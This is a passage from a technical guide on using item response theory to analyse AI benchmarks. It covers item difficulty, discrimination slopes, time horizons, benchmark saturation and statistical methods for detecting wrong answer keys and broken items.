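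Linking restores the old difficulties only if the same curves hold for both pools. If the newer models had seen the answer to item C in training, C's linked difficulty would drop below 2 while A and B stayed at 0. The analyst can check for this by plotting the new linked difficulties against the old ones. If only a few items are far from the diagonal, they are worth examining individually. If most are, no choice of $s$ and $m$ will put both generations of models on one scale.

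A link also needs enough shared models. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares MMLU and MMLU-Pro scores for six models tested on both. It uses total scores, but linking fitted abilities poses a similar problem. On the log-odds scale, MMLU-Pro scores rose by 0.98 units for each unit of MMLU, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 1.16. That interval is consistent with the two tests sharing a unit, but also with their units differing by 15%. On raw percentages, the slope was 1.31. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference in unit would take roughly 23 to 31 shared models, and recommends choosing them from the whole range of earlier scores and from several model families.

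### Items and models on one axis

Item difficulties and model abilities share a scale, so an analyst can plot both along one line, with the models on one side and the items on the other. In human testing, this plot is called a Wright map, after the psychometrician Benjamin Wright. The table below gives the same information for an invented benchmark of 100 items and 40 models.

| Position on the scale | Models | Items |
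|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 1 to 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 0 to 1 | 8 | 28 |
| −1 to 0 | 7 | 35 |
| −2 to −1 | 5 | 25 |

Item difficulties are concentrated around the abilities of the weaker models. Twelve models have abilities above 2, but only two items have difficulties above 2. If every item had a slope of 1.5 and a difficulty in the middle of its band, a model at ability 1 would solve about 22 more items than a model at 0, while a model at 4 would solve fewer than two more than a model at 3. Chance alone typically changes the gap between the models at 3 and 4 by about 1.7 items, so a single run could easily rank them in the wrong order.

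When an item's midpoint falls in a gap between a cluster of weak models and a cluster of strong ones, it could be almost anywhere in that gap. It helps to plot each difficulty estimate with its interval and to put items that no model solved in a separate row at the top. Nearly flat items should also be marked, since a curve that hardly rises has no clear midpoint.

The map can mislead readers about items whose ceiling is below 1, because a model far above such an item's difficulty may still fail it often. For example, an item with $b = 0$ and a ceiling of 0.6 looks easy on the map, yet the best models would fail it four times in ten.

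### The difficulty ceiling in *Lost in Benchmarks*

Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for 11 well-known benchmarks, with 41,871 items in total, in a paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. They ran 12 language models. Eight were strong for their time, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5. The other four, such as Vicuna-7B, were chosen because they were weak, so that some models would get easy items wrong. The team then fitted four-parameter curves to all the answers with its neural estimator, PSN-IRT.

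The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the top models had abilities well above 3.0, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that even the hardest questions were far below the level of the best models. The easiest benchmark was ARC-C, a set of school science questions, with an average difficulty of −1.16. MMLU averaged −0.84. The hardest benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) at 0.19, Chinese SimpleQA (a test of factual knowledge) at 0.27, and TheoremQA (a test of applying theorems) at 0.65.

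They also measured headroom, an idea they took from Vania and colleagues. An item's headroom is the slope of its curve at the ability of the best model in the pool. This slope is $a(d - c)\,L(1 - L)$, where $L$ is the logistic fraction from the curve's formula.

If the best model has an ability of 3, item A has a headroom of 0.005, B has 0.07 and C has 0.21, so a slightly better model would gain most on C. But an item with a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 6 has the same headroom as A, because the best model's ability is far below the point where the curve rises. Low headroom can mean that an item is too easy or too hard, and the analyst needs the map to tell which.

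Zhou and colleagues found average headroom ranging from 0.004 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to about 0.014 for GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA. At a slope of 0.014, one more unit of ability would raise the expected score by roughly 1.4 percentage points. They took the low values as a sign of widespread saturation.

The exact positions are open to doubt because twelve right-or-wrong answers can form only $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ different patterns, so on average at least ten items share each pattern that occurs. Items with the same pattern cannot be told apart by their answers, so any difference between their estimates comes from the network and its training. Even so, the fit produces four numbers for every item, a total of 167,484, from 502,452 answers.

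With so few answers, a hard item is difficult to tell apart from a flawed one. Suppose four of the eight strong models solve an item, in no particular order of ability, and none of the weak models do. The item's curve could have a ceiling of 1 and a difficulty near the strong models' abilities, or a ceiling of 0.5 and a much lower difficulty. Both curves fit the twelve answers about equally well, but only the first gives the item a high difficulty.

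Later results suggest that the second explanation was often wrong. The estimated ceilings for GPQA Diamond averaged 0.64, so if they were correct, no model could be expected to score more than about 64%. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists six models with scores between 92.6% and 96.0%. Leaked answers may have raised some of these scores, but a large part of the gap probably comes from questions that were too hard for 2024 models and that the fit treated as unanswerable. Zhou and colleagues had interpreted the low ceilings in scientific benchmarks as evidence of flawed questions. Many GPQA Diamond items must have been harder than estimated, with more headroom.

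The same objection is weaker for ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU. Their average ceilings were between 0.89 and 0.95, which leaves little room for difficulty that the curve's location doesn't show, so the finding that they had become easy for strong models is more secure.

The team's own checks don't show whether the locations would hold for a different set of models, which is what a user of $b$ needs to know. PSN-IRT predicted about 80% of hidden answers correctly, against about 72% for the best conventional four-parameter fit. When the researchers refitted it on random subsets of the items, the difficulties correlated with the original ones at between 0.74 and 0.95. But every refit used the same 12 models, so answering the question would require a new pool.

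### How fast the top of the scale moves

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows how quickly a set of items can go from above every model's ability to below that of the best models. Epoch AI, a research group, launched it in July 2025 with 50 research-level mathematics problems, 48 of which it kept private for testing. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems, and a program can check the answers. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, reports a best early score of 6.3%, or three of the 48 problems, by OpenAI's o4-mini. 量子位, a Chinese technology outlet, puts it at about 5% in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

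GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which equals 40 of the 41 private problems in a revised version of the set. 量子位 reported that Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved before.

In July 2025 nobody could have estimated most of these difficulties. 量子位 reported that all the models together had solved only three problems, so for the rest the data showed only that their difficulties were above the abilities of the models tested. As a rough measure of the change since then, going from 3 of 48 to 40 of 41 takes an increase of 6.4 units in ability under the Rasch model if all items are equally hard. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. If the items differ in difficulty, the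 increase must be larger.

The calculation assumes that the old and new problem sets are equally hard, which is doubtful. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that in November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem, because more and more models were running out. In January 2026 it fixed an error in one problem's wording and another in a grading program. Some of the apparent difficulty in 2025 therefore came from errors and tight token limits.

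But repairs can't explain most of the rise. Even if the January and June changes affected 21 different private problems, 27 stayed the same. At most three of those had been solved at launch, and Astra missed only one problem in its reported run, so at least 23 unchanged problems must have gone from unsolved to solved in 14 months, though with a larger token budget. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems. That access did not appear to help GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI found that the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others.

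Many MMLU-Pro items were also very easy for the newer models in the OpenEval data. Easy items can still separate weak models, and Tier 4 still separates Claude Opus 5 (73.2%) from GPT-5.6 Sol (83.0%). But Tier 4 can no longer measure progress beyond Astra.

A harder benchmark may have the opposite problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collected 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026 and asked five AI systems to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Astra scored 3%, or two problems. For the problems no system solved, an analyst again knows only a lower limit on the difficulty. Measuring the next model requires items of a difficulty between the two sets, and asking experts may not find them. 量子位 reports that Epoch AI's page of sample problems once suggested that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades.

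### Difficulty measured by human time

If difficulty depends so much on the pool, it would help to tie it to something outside the models. One candidate is the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses this in its time horizons. It estimates how long each task takes people with the relevant skills, and then fits each model's chance of success against the logarithm of that time:

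$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)}$$

Here $t$ is the time humans take to complete the task, $\beta$ is the model's slope, and $h$ is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The formula resembles an item characteristic curve with $\log_2 t$ as the difficulty and $\log_2 h$ as the ability, but the difficulty comes from human completion times, and the slope belongs to the model instead of the item.

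Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. It has a 77% chance of succeeding on a 30-minute task, a 50% chance on a two-hour task and a 23% chance on an eight-hour task. It succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model is reliable on two-hour tasks.

Human time gives the scale a unit that people understand. It also gives a task a position before any model has solved it, when responses alone would only place it somewhere above every model in the pool. But the analyst has to assume that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which is false for some tasks. Copying a thousand entries from one format to another and finding a short proof may each take a person a day, but a model may do the copying in seconds and never find the proof. Such differences appear as unexplained scatter around the curve.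 With a large enough response matrix, an analyst can measure the scatter by plotting each item's $b$ against the logarithm of its human time.

Completion times also depend on who attempts the task, since a specialist may finish in ten minutes what takes a newcomer a day. Costa recommends that researchers collecting human baselines report the participants' expertise, give them the same tools and time limits as the models, and document who was excluded. If researchers time only successful attempts, the hardest tasks will seem shorter than they are, because many people will have given up on them.

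A scale in minutes can also change when the tasks change. Costa compared seven systems that had results under both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's time horizons. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose by 1.21 for each unit of the old ones, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. A twofold difference between two systems under the old version therefore became about a 2.3-fold difference under the new one. With a perfect measure of difficulty, replacing some tasks would not stretch the scale. Seven systems is a small sample, and the lower end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no stretching, but it is still safer to compare horizons within one version than across two.

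### Difficulty measured by rated demands

Neither $b$ nor human time shows why an item is hard. The most difficult item that Zhou and colleagues print, with $b = 1.73$, requires a short program that counts matching pairs in a list. The programming is simple, but the tests compare the result with the text string '3', so a program that returns the number 3 fails. Many models may have solved the problem and missed the format. On the map, this item would appear beside questions that need advanced knowledge or long reasoning.

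In mathematics, too, a problem without a shortcut can be much harder for a model than one with a shortcut, even if a person who works through both in full finds them equally hard. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, said that AI systems had previously tended to find numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

Rating an item's demands is a way to record such reasons. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, by a different Zhou with Pacchiardi and others, introduced a method called ADeLe. According to Hongli Zhou and colleagues, ADeLe uses written rubrics to rate the cognitive demands of items and builds a profile of each AI system's capabilities from the results. For instance, a rubric might distinguish a question that needs one step of reasoning from one that needs ten.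 For each kind of demand, the analyst can then look for the level at which a model starts to fail.

Like human time, a rating doesn't depend on which models are in the pool. Ratings can also record several kinds of difficulty for one item. A chemistry question may need a lot of knowledge and little reasoning, and a logic puzzle the reverse, even though both have the same $b$. If a model fails the chemistry question and solves the puzzle, the ratings suggest that it lacks knowledge rather than reasoning ability.

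These advantages require that different raters, whether people or language models, apply the rubrics consistently, and that the rubrics cover whatever makes items hard in practice. Raters using a rubric for reasoning and knowledge would rate the pair-counting program as easy because the rubric doesn't account for the quotation marks. Items with low rated demands but a high $b$ are therefore good candidates for inspection. An analyst who wants a single difficulty value also has to decide how to combine the demands, for example whether extensive knowledge can make up for weak reasoning.

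Rubrics are more specific than a general comparison of wording. When Hongli Zhou and colleagues replaced each item's identifier in PSN-IRT with a numerical summary of its text, prediction accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.1%. They suggest that questions with similar meanings need not be similarly difficult. Text may still be useful for predicting difficulty, because the comparison was with identifiers, which let the network learn about each item directly from the models' answers. When no model has attempted an item, a rating or the time a human takes to complete it may be the only estimate of its difficulty.

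## Reading discrimination from the slope

Two hypothetical items, A and B, both have a difficulty of 0, but A has a discrimination, or slope, of 2 and B has a discrimination of 0.5. As ability increases from −0.5 to 0.5, the chance of solving A rises from 0.27 to 0.73, while the chance of solving B rises only from 0.44 to 0.56.

Suppose two models with those abilities attempt each item once. On A, there is a 53% chance that only the stronger model succeeds and a 7% chance that only the weaker one does. On B, the chances are 32% and 19%. When only one model succeeds, it is the stronger one 88% of the time on A and 62% of the time on B. On an item with a slope of 0, it would be the stronger one half the time. Hofmann and colleagues note that a flat curve implies that even some very able models failed the item.

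The Fisher information of an item measures how much its answer narrows the estimate of ability. In the two-parameter model it is

$$I(\theta) = a^2\,P(\theta)\,\big(1 - P(\theta)\big)$$

At an ability of 0, this gives 1 for A and 0.0625 for B, so sixteen items like B measure an average model's ability as precisely as one item like A.

### How the slope weights each answer

The log-likelihood of one model's answers $y_j$, with the item parameters known, shows why the two-parameter model weights each right answer by the item's slope:

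$$\log L(\theta) = \theta \sum_j a_j y_j \;-\; \sum_j a_j b_j y_j \;-\; \sum_j \log\big(1 + e^{a_j(\theta - b_j)}\big)$$

Only the first term contains both $\theta$ and the answers, so the answers affect the ability estimate only through the weighted score $\sum a_j y_j$, which is a sufficient statistic. The most probable ability is the one at which the expected weighted score, $\sum a_j P_j(\theta)$, equals the observed one.

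Takayama and Shimizu saw the effect of this equation in MMLU. When they plotted ability in high school government and politics against the average probability of the correct option, the points formed several curved bands, one made up mostly of models derived from Mistral. After they weighted the averages by slope, the bands nearly merged. They point out that the merging follows from the equation, so it is not evidence that the model families answer alike.

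Weighting helps when the shallow items are mostly noise. In a benchmark of 50 items like A and 50 like B, plain accuracy on all 100 measures a model near ability 0 less precisely than plain accuracy on the 50 steep items alone (an information of 39 against 50). The weighted score reaches 53 because it uses the shallow items but gives their noise less weight.

Weighting items by slope can let a few items dominate the ability estimate. If ten items have a slope of 5 and ninety have a slope of 0.5, the ten carry 53% of the total weight. If those ten share a passage or a prompt template, the estimate will largely reflect how well models handle it. The shared feature may even have caused the high slopes, since items that models tend to get right or wrong together shift the ability scale towards what those items have in common.

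Very high slopes are common when the pool of models is small. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) fitted two-parameter curves to 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions. Between 14% and 26% of the slopes exceeded 5, depending on the starting values, and they capped these at 5. Even after capping, each of these items has 3.4 times the weight of the median item, whose slope was 1.49. Re-estimating the abilities without the steepest tenth of the items is a useful check on whether the ranking depends on them. Bulut's ranking on SWE-bench Verified hardly depended on the weighting.

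Qu and colleagues compared model rankings by ability and by accuracy on seven sets of tasks. The more the slopes varied relative to their mean, the less the two rankings agreed. On the MATH benchmark, Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B ranked substantially higher by ability than by accuracy, and the researchers suggest that accuracy may underestimate such models. But the overall pattern is almost mathematically guaranteed, because equal slopes would make the two rankings identical, and it does not show which ranking is better. One way to decide would be to check which better predicts results on tasks outside the benchmark.

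*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, argues that IRT implicitly replaces one definition of capability with another. Readers who treat the ability score as a refined version of accuracy will then misread a gap between two models that solved the same number of items. Leaderboards that rank by ability should at least show accuracy beside it.

A floor changes the weights, since a weak model's right answer to a hard multiple-choice question is probably a guess. If item A had four options and a floor of 0.25, a right answer would have a weight of 1.6 for a model at ability 0 but only 0.14 for a model at −2.

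### Steep only near the item's difficulty

Item C has a slope of 2, like A, but a difficulty of 2. Between abilities of 1.5 and 2.5, the chance of solving C rises by 0.46, while the chance of solving A rises by only 0.04, from 0.95 to 0.99. The chance of solving the shallow item B rises by 0.10, which is more than for A. Above an ability of about 2.2, B also has more Fisher information than A. Hofmann and colleagues observe that a higher slope adds much information only when the item's difficulty is close to the model's ability. Further away, a higher slope can reduce the information, as A and B show.

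A whole benchmark can stop separating models in this way. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek 3.1 scored 87.6%, 91% and 91.5% on MATH-500. On one of their own proof-writing tasks, the same models scored 35%, 94% and 49%. MATH-500 may contain many steep items, but most were too easy to separate these three models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sharma and colleagues found that precision was highest at moderate abilities and dropped sharply above 0, where the strongest models were. The subset had many hard questions, with half above a difficulty of 0.41, but probably too few of them had steep curves. Engineering had the highest median difficulty (1.65) and the lowest median slope (0.77), whereas computer science and AI had a median difficulty of about 0.10 and a median slope of 2.63. The ability at which precision peaked changed with the starting values of the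 fit, so the exact ability at which precision falls is uncertain, but the hardest and steepest domains stayed the same.

### How the pool of models changes the slope

When ability is measured in standard deviations across the models, adding many weak models makes the unit larger and every slope steeper, even though no model's chance of solving any item has changed. Linking the old and new fits through the models they share removes this effect.

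Linking cannot help when an item separates weak models from strong ones but does not separate the models within each group. An item might, for example, require an unusual answer format. Fifty weak models, all with ability close to −1, solve it 5% of the time because they rarely get the format right. Fifty strong models, all with ability close to 1, solve it 70% of the time, and ability makes no difference among them. The fitted slope is about 1.9, nearly as steep as A's, yet the item cannot show which of two strong models is better. Without the weak models, the slope would be about 0.

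Such an item appears on a binned curve as a jump followed by a plateau. The analyst can also refit the curves using only the models that matter for the decision, or recompute the item-rest correlation among them. Some drop in the correlation is normal even for a good item, because these models differ less in ability.

### Flat items have no usable difficulty

Many programs estimate a slope $a$ and an intercept $\beta$ for each item and calculate the difficulty as $b = -\beta/a$. When $a$ is close to 0, this ratio is meaningless. Suppose $\beta = 1$, so that a model of average ability has a 73% chance of success. With a slope of 1, the difficulty is −1. With a slope of 0.05 it is −20, and with a slope of −0.05 it is +20. The last two curves are nearly flat and almost identical, but their difficulties make one item look extremely easy and the other extremely hard.

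Takayama and Shimizu estimated a slope of exactly 0 for 3,697 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, which left those questions with no defined difficulty. A few others had tiny positive slopes and such extreme difficulties that they dominated the average standard error, so the researchers summarised difficulties by their median. For a flat item, it is better to report the chance of success at average ability, which depends only on the intercept and stays stable.

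### Why some MMLU subjects have low slopes

A low slope can also mean that the item measures something other than the main ability. The results by subject in the same study, from November 2026, show how hard it is to tell when this is the case. Takayama and Shimizu combined records of 6,544 model entries and fitted each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately. The table lists the three subjects with the highest mean slopes and the three with the lowest, with slopes multiplied by 1.702 to match the formulas used here. The last column is the variance of the largest component of the item correlations divided by that of the second largest, so a high value means that one ability dominates.

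| Subject | Questions | Mean slope | Share with zero slope | Median difficulty | First component ÷ second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 193 | 3.29 | 3% | −0.94 | 10.8 |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 3.20 | 12% | −0.93 | 10.6 |
| High school psychology | 545 | 3.18 | 11% | −0.90 | 12.7 |
| College mathematics | 100 | 0.41 | 58% | 1.19 | 3.3 |
| Abstract algebra | 100 | 0.30 | 46% | 2.11 | 1.7 |
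| High school mathematics | 270 | 0.27 | 45% | 2.33 | 1.9 |

Takayama and Shimizu gave each MMLU subject its own ability scale, so a difference in skill between mathematics and other subjects cannot explain the flat mathematics curves they found. There is some evidence for such a difference. The factor analysis in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found a group of MMLU items that seemed to require formal, multi-step reasoning, including an abstract algebra item on polynomial rings. A separate skill of this kind could flatten the mathematics curves if all subjects were fitted together.

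Several skills within each mathematics subject could explain this. The last column suggests as much, and a single factor also left larger unexplained correlations between items in these subjects (0.14 to 0.19, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 in the top three). But the second influence may not be a mathematical skill. Models that guess may favour one option letter, which would make questions with the same correct letter correlate.

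Guessing is probably a large part of the explanation. Most of the records come from an archived leaderboard that measured the probability of each option directly after the question, so the models could not reason before answering. Many of them must have been close to guessing on mathematics, and the curves for those items must start to rise only at abilities above the pool's range. An average model has a 35% chance of solving an item with a slope of 0.27 and a difficulty of 2.33, which is close to the 25% chance from guessing among four options. The OpenEval data fit this account. The mean item-rest correlation was −0.02 for MMLU items that fewer than 20% of models solved and 0.46 for those that 60% to 80% solved.

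Having to calculate without showing working cannot fully explain the low slopes, because global facts, which tests knowledge, had a mean slope of only 0.44. In professional law, 43% of the questions had a zero slope, although the others were of about average difficulty. Some of these questions may have wrong answer keys, since the fit did not allow negative slopes and a wrong key could therefore appear as a zero slope. But for faults alone to explain the low slopes, about half the questions in the three mathematics subjects would have to be faulty, which is hard to believe.

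A new run with stronger models that can reason before answering would help separate these explanations. If the mathematics slopes rose, the questions were sound and the old test conditions caused the low slopes. Until someone does this, a low slope is a reason to inspect a question, not to delete it. Keeping only the steepest items would remove much of MMLU's mathematics.

The low slopes for engineering questions in Humanity's Last Exam could reflect a separate engineering skill, because Sharma and colleagues fit all domains on one scale. Domain labels explained 3.5% of the variance in the main components of the answers, compared with an average of 3.1% by chance in simulations with a single ability. A clearly separate engineering skill is therefore unlikely to explain the low slopes, although 29 models are too few to rule out a small one.

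### How stable slopes are

Slopes change more than difficulties when the set of models changes. The OpenEval researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 72 models, with replacement, from a pool of 122 and recomputed the statistics for 1,000 MMLU-Pro items each time. On average, the solve rates correlated with those from their original 72 models at 0.992, and the item-rest correlations at 0.973. Leaving out one developer's models at a time changed the statistics even less. Removing OpenAI's 21 models had the largest effect, with the solve rates correlating with the full-pool values at 0.994 and the item-rest correlations at 0.988.

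These figures give more confidence in the order of the items than in the value for any single item. The average standard error of an item-rest correlation was 0.07, so an observed value of 0.30 is compatible with a true value between about 0.16 and 0.44. The test was also lenient, because the samples shared many models with the original pool. The results may not carry over to fitted slopes, which have no upper limit, unlike correlations.

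*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a harsher test of fitted slopes. The researchers split their pool of up to 192 models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and compared the slopes of the 25 steepest items in the first fit with their slopes in the second. Without priors, these items kept on average only 28% of their slope on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse, and 38% on HarmBench. With priors on the slopes and intercepts, they kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

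Some shrinkage is inevitable because the steepest estimates in any sample are partly due to luck. Part of the improvement is also automatic, because the same prior pulls the slopes in both halves towards the same value. But some of the differences between items are real, since statistical tests rejected equal slopes on all eight of the study's safety benchmarks. The unregularised fits mainly exaggerate the largest slopes, which are the ones people looking for good items will pick.

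Changing the items can also alter slopes, because the items define the ability scale. An algebra question may have a shallow slope in a benchmark of mostly history questions and a steep one among other algebra questions. Translation also affects slopes. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that they are substantially less stable across languages than difficulties are.

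### Rules of thumb from human testing

Frank Baker's textbook *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, written for human tests, gives a common set of labels for slopes: low from 0.35 to 0.64, moderate from 0.65 to 1.34, high from 1.35 to 1.69, and very high above 1.70. By these labels, item B's slope is low and item A's is very high.

The labels transfer badly to language models. Pupils who sit the same examination tend to be similar in ability, while a pool of models may range from very small to very large, and this wider spread raises every slope. Bulut's median slope of 2.3 on SWE-bench Verified would put more than half the tasks in the "very high" category, probably as much because of the range of agents as the quality of the tasks. Notation can also change the label, since a slope of 1 in Takayama and Shimizu's formula looks moderate but counts as very high in Baker's.

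Items that separate people well may not separate models well. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) compared how well reading-comprehension questions did each, using 42 language models in 168 model-prompt combinations. Among questions for the same level of language proficiency, item-rest correlations across the models had a rank correlation of only 0.231 with discrimination among human learners. Noise in both measures lowers that figure somewhat, but the correlation is still far too weak to justify applying discrimination thresholds from human testing to models.

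Evaluators learn more from the rise in the chance of success between two abilities they care about, reported with its uncertainty, than from any label. For item A, the chance rises by 0.46 between abilities of −0.5 and 0.5. When the slope is estimated from 100 models, its standard error gives a 95% interval for this rise of about 0.29 to 0.60, even if the difficulty is known exactly. With 30 models, the interval is 0.14 to 0.70, which includes both shallow and very steep items.

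## Finding wrong answer keys and other broken items

A low slope is a reason to check an item for errors, and a curve that falls as ability rises is a stronger reason. Broken items can make a strong model rank below weaker ones. In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest GSM8K score but rose to second place after reviewers revised the benchmark, according to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025).

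### What the curve of a broken item looks like

A curve that falls as models get more capable is the clearest sign of a wrong answer key. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested six sizes of the Qwen3 model on each question 20 times. In one GSM8K problem, a man staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8 AM to 11 PM. The correct total is 1,800, but the key is 360 because its author stopped counting at 11 AM. From smallest to largest, the models matched the key 6, 19, 3, 0, 0 and 0 times. The three largest answered 1,800 every time.

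On a multiple-choice question, a wrong key usually produces a gentler fall. Suppose the question has $k$ options and a model that does not know the answer picks one at random. Its chance of choosing the truly correct option is $1/k + (1 - 1/k)L$, where $L$ is the logistic fraction from the curve's formula. The remaining probability spreads evenly over the $k - 1$ wrong options, so the chance of matching a wrong key is

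$$P(\theta) = \frac{1 - L}{k}$$

With four options, a slope of 2 and a difficulty of 0, a model's chance of choosing the wrong option marked as correct in the key falls from 22% at an ability of −1 to 12% at 0 and 3% at 1. In a table of solve rates, the item looks like a very hard question. The fall is steep only if weak models tend to choose that option or the item has just two options.

An item's curve is flat when ability does not help models match the key. One MMLU econometrics item asks about "an identical situation to that of question 21", but the models never see question 21. Another MMLU item asks for the name of a fallacy and offers both "irrelevant conclusion" and "ignoratio elenchi", which are two names for the same thing, but only the first is keyed as correct. The six models tested by Hu and colleagues matched the key 20, 0, 20, 19, 0 and 1 times out of 20, so most of them had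 a firm preference that was unrelated to their size. A sound item can also have a flat curve if models guess or if the item depends on a separate skill.

If strong models split between two defensible answers, the curve rises and then levels off at a low ceiling. For example, a question in JudgeBench, a test for models that judge other models' answers, asks how viruses most commonly kill cells. The key is programmed cell death, but many textbooks would also support another option, that the cell bursts. If nearly all strong models choose the answer that is not in the key, the curve falls instead. A question that is too hard for the models tested can also get a low estimated ceiling, as probably happened with many GPQA Diamond items.

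Items that all models solve, or that none do, have no curve to fit, but they can still be broken. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) set aside 1,685 items on which all 108 text-generating models in their pool gave the same answer. On 27 of these, that answer contradicted the key. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged that 22 had the wrong label and five had no single best answer. Most of these items offered only two answers, so models that found them too hard should have been right about half the time. But on an open-ended benchmark such as FrontierMath, an item that no model solves is often just hard.

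### What breaks an item

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, list four causes of bad items: a wrong key, faulty grading, ambiguity, and testing something other than the intended skill. Truong and colleagues found examples of each.

Wrong keys are often clerical errors. In an MMLU chemistry question, an equation was mistakenly listed as option 1, which moved every real option down one place, so the key pointed to the wrong one. In a scanned Thai examination, text-recognition software misread the numeral seven as a three, which removed the correct answer from the options.

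Graders can reject correct answers because of their format. One GSM8K problem gives prices as \$0.25 and \$0.50, and the total is seven dollars. The grading program accepted "\$7" and rejected "\$7.00", so it penalised models that followed the question's price format.

Ambiguous questions leave out information the answer depends on. In another GSM8K problem, Ezra reads twice as many books as Ahmed in an hour and then decides to read 150 more. The answer key is correct only if Ahmed also keeps reading and keeps pace, but that information is not in the question.

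Some items measure something other than what they were written to test. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asks in heavy slang for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", meaning a woman, to see whether the model will write a negative stereotype. Models that didn't know the slang got better scores because they wrote about actual birds.

All four faults can flatten a curve or turn it downwards, so its shape does not show which one is present.

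### A small case with ten models

Suppose ten models are ranked from 1 (weakest) to 10 (strongest) by their scores on the other items, and in that order they score 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 on one item. The four models that solve it have an average rank of 2.75, and the six that fail have an average rank of 7.33. The correlation between rank and score on this item is about −0.78.

Chance is unlikely to explain this pattern in a single item. If ability were irrelevant, the four right answers could fall on any four of the ten models, which gives 210 equally likely arrangements. Only the observed arrangement and the one in which the four weakest models succeed are this extreme, so the probability is just under 1%. But a benchmark with 1,000 such items would produce about ten of these patterns by chance, so searching a whole benchmark will turn up some false alarms.

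The pattern suggests a wrong key because strong models are usually right, and here they all disagree with it. If the item has four options and the five weakest models were guessing, the chance that at least four of them would match the key is only 1.6%, so the weak models that matched it more likely made the same mistake as the key's author. With two options the chance is 19%, so guessing is quite plausible.

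Strong models may also do worse than weak ones on an item for reasons other than a wrong answer key. The grader may reject the longer or more precise answers that strong models give. The question may mislead only models that can follow a certain line of reasoning. Or the weak models may have seen the question and its answer in training.

The next step is to read the six failing models' answers. If they all gave the same answer and it is correct, changing the key reverses the scores on the item and changes the correlation to +0.78. Six different answers would suggest that the question is vague or very hard.

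### Fitting each item with two ceilings

Land and Bikel turned this reasoning into a statistical test. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. Four ask which of several responses to a prompt is best. The other three are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and MATH. They left out near-copies of other models, so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more. They also removed the 1,685 items with unanimous answers and 137 with tied or invalid answers, leaving 19,164 items.

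They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 well-behaved items, those whose scores correlated at more than 0.2 with accuracy on the rest of the same subset. This limits the damage that broken items can do to the ability scale. They then held the abilities fixed and fitted every item twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0. The slope, difficulty and floor could vary in both fits. The indicator is the difference between the two average log-likelihoods per model:

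$$\Delta\ell = \ell(d = 0) - \ell(d = 1)$$

The curve rises from its floor $c$ to 1 when the ceiling is 1, but when the ceiling is 0 it becomes $c(1 - L)$ and falls from $c$ to 0, the shape derived above for a wrong key. A positive $\Delta\ell$ means the falling curve fits better.

For the ten models above, with abilities spread like a normal sample, no rising curve fits better than a flat line at 0.4, which has an average log-likelihood of −0.67. The best falling curve reaches about −0.25. With ten models, this difference of 0.42 makes the observed scores roughly 70 times as probable under the falling curve as under the flat line. The difference is 0.385 for one of the faulty items that Land and Bikel print, a JavaScript task whose preferred solution returns one number instead of two.

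They compared the two forced fits because the freely estimated ceiling ranks items poorly. It was above 0.999 for 12,357 items, so it barely separates them. The free fit can also converge to a poor solution. For example, it gave one mislabelled item a ceiling of 0.73, although a falling curve described the answers better.

The table shows how many of the highest-ranked items had wrong labels under this method and several alternatives.

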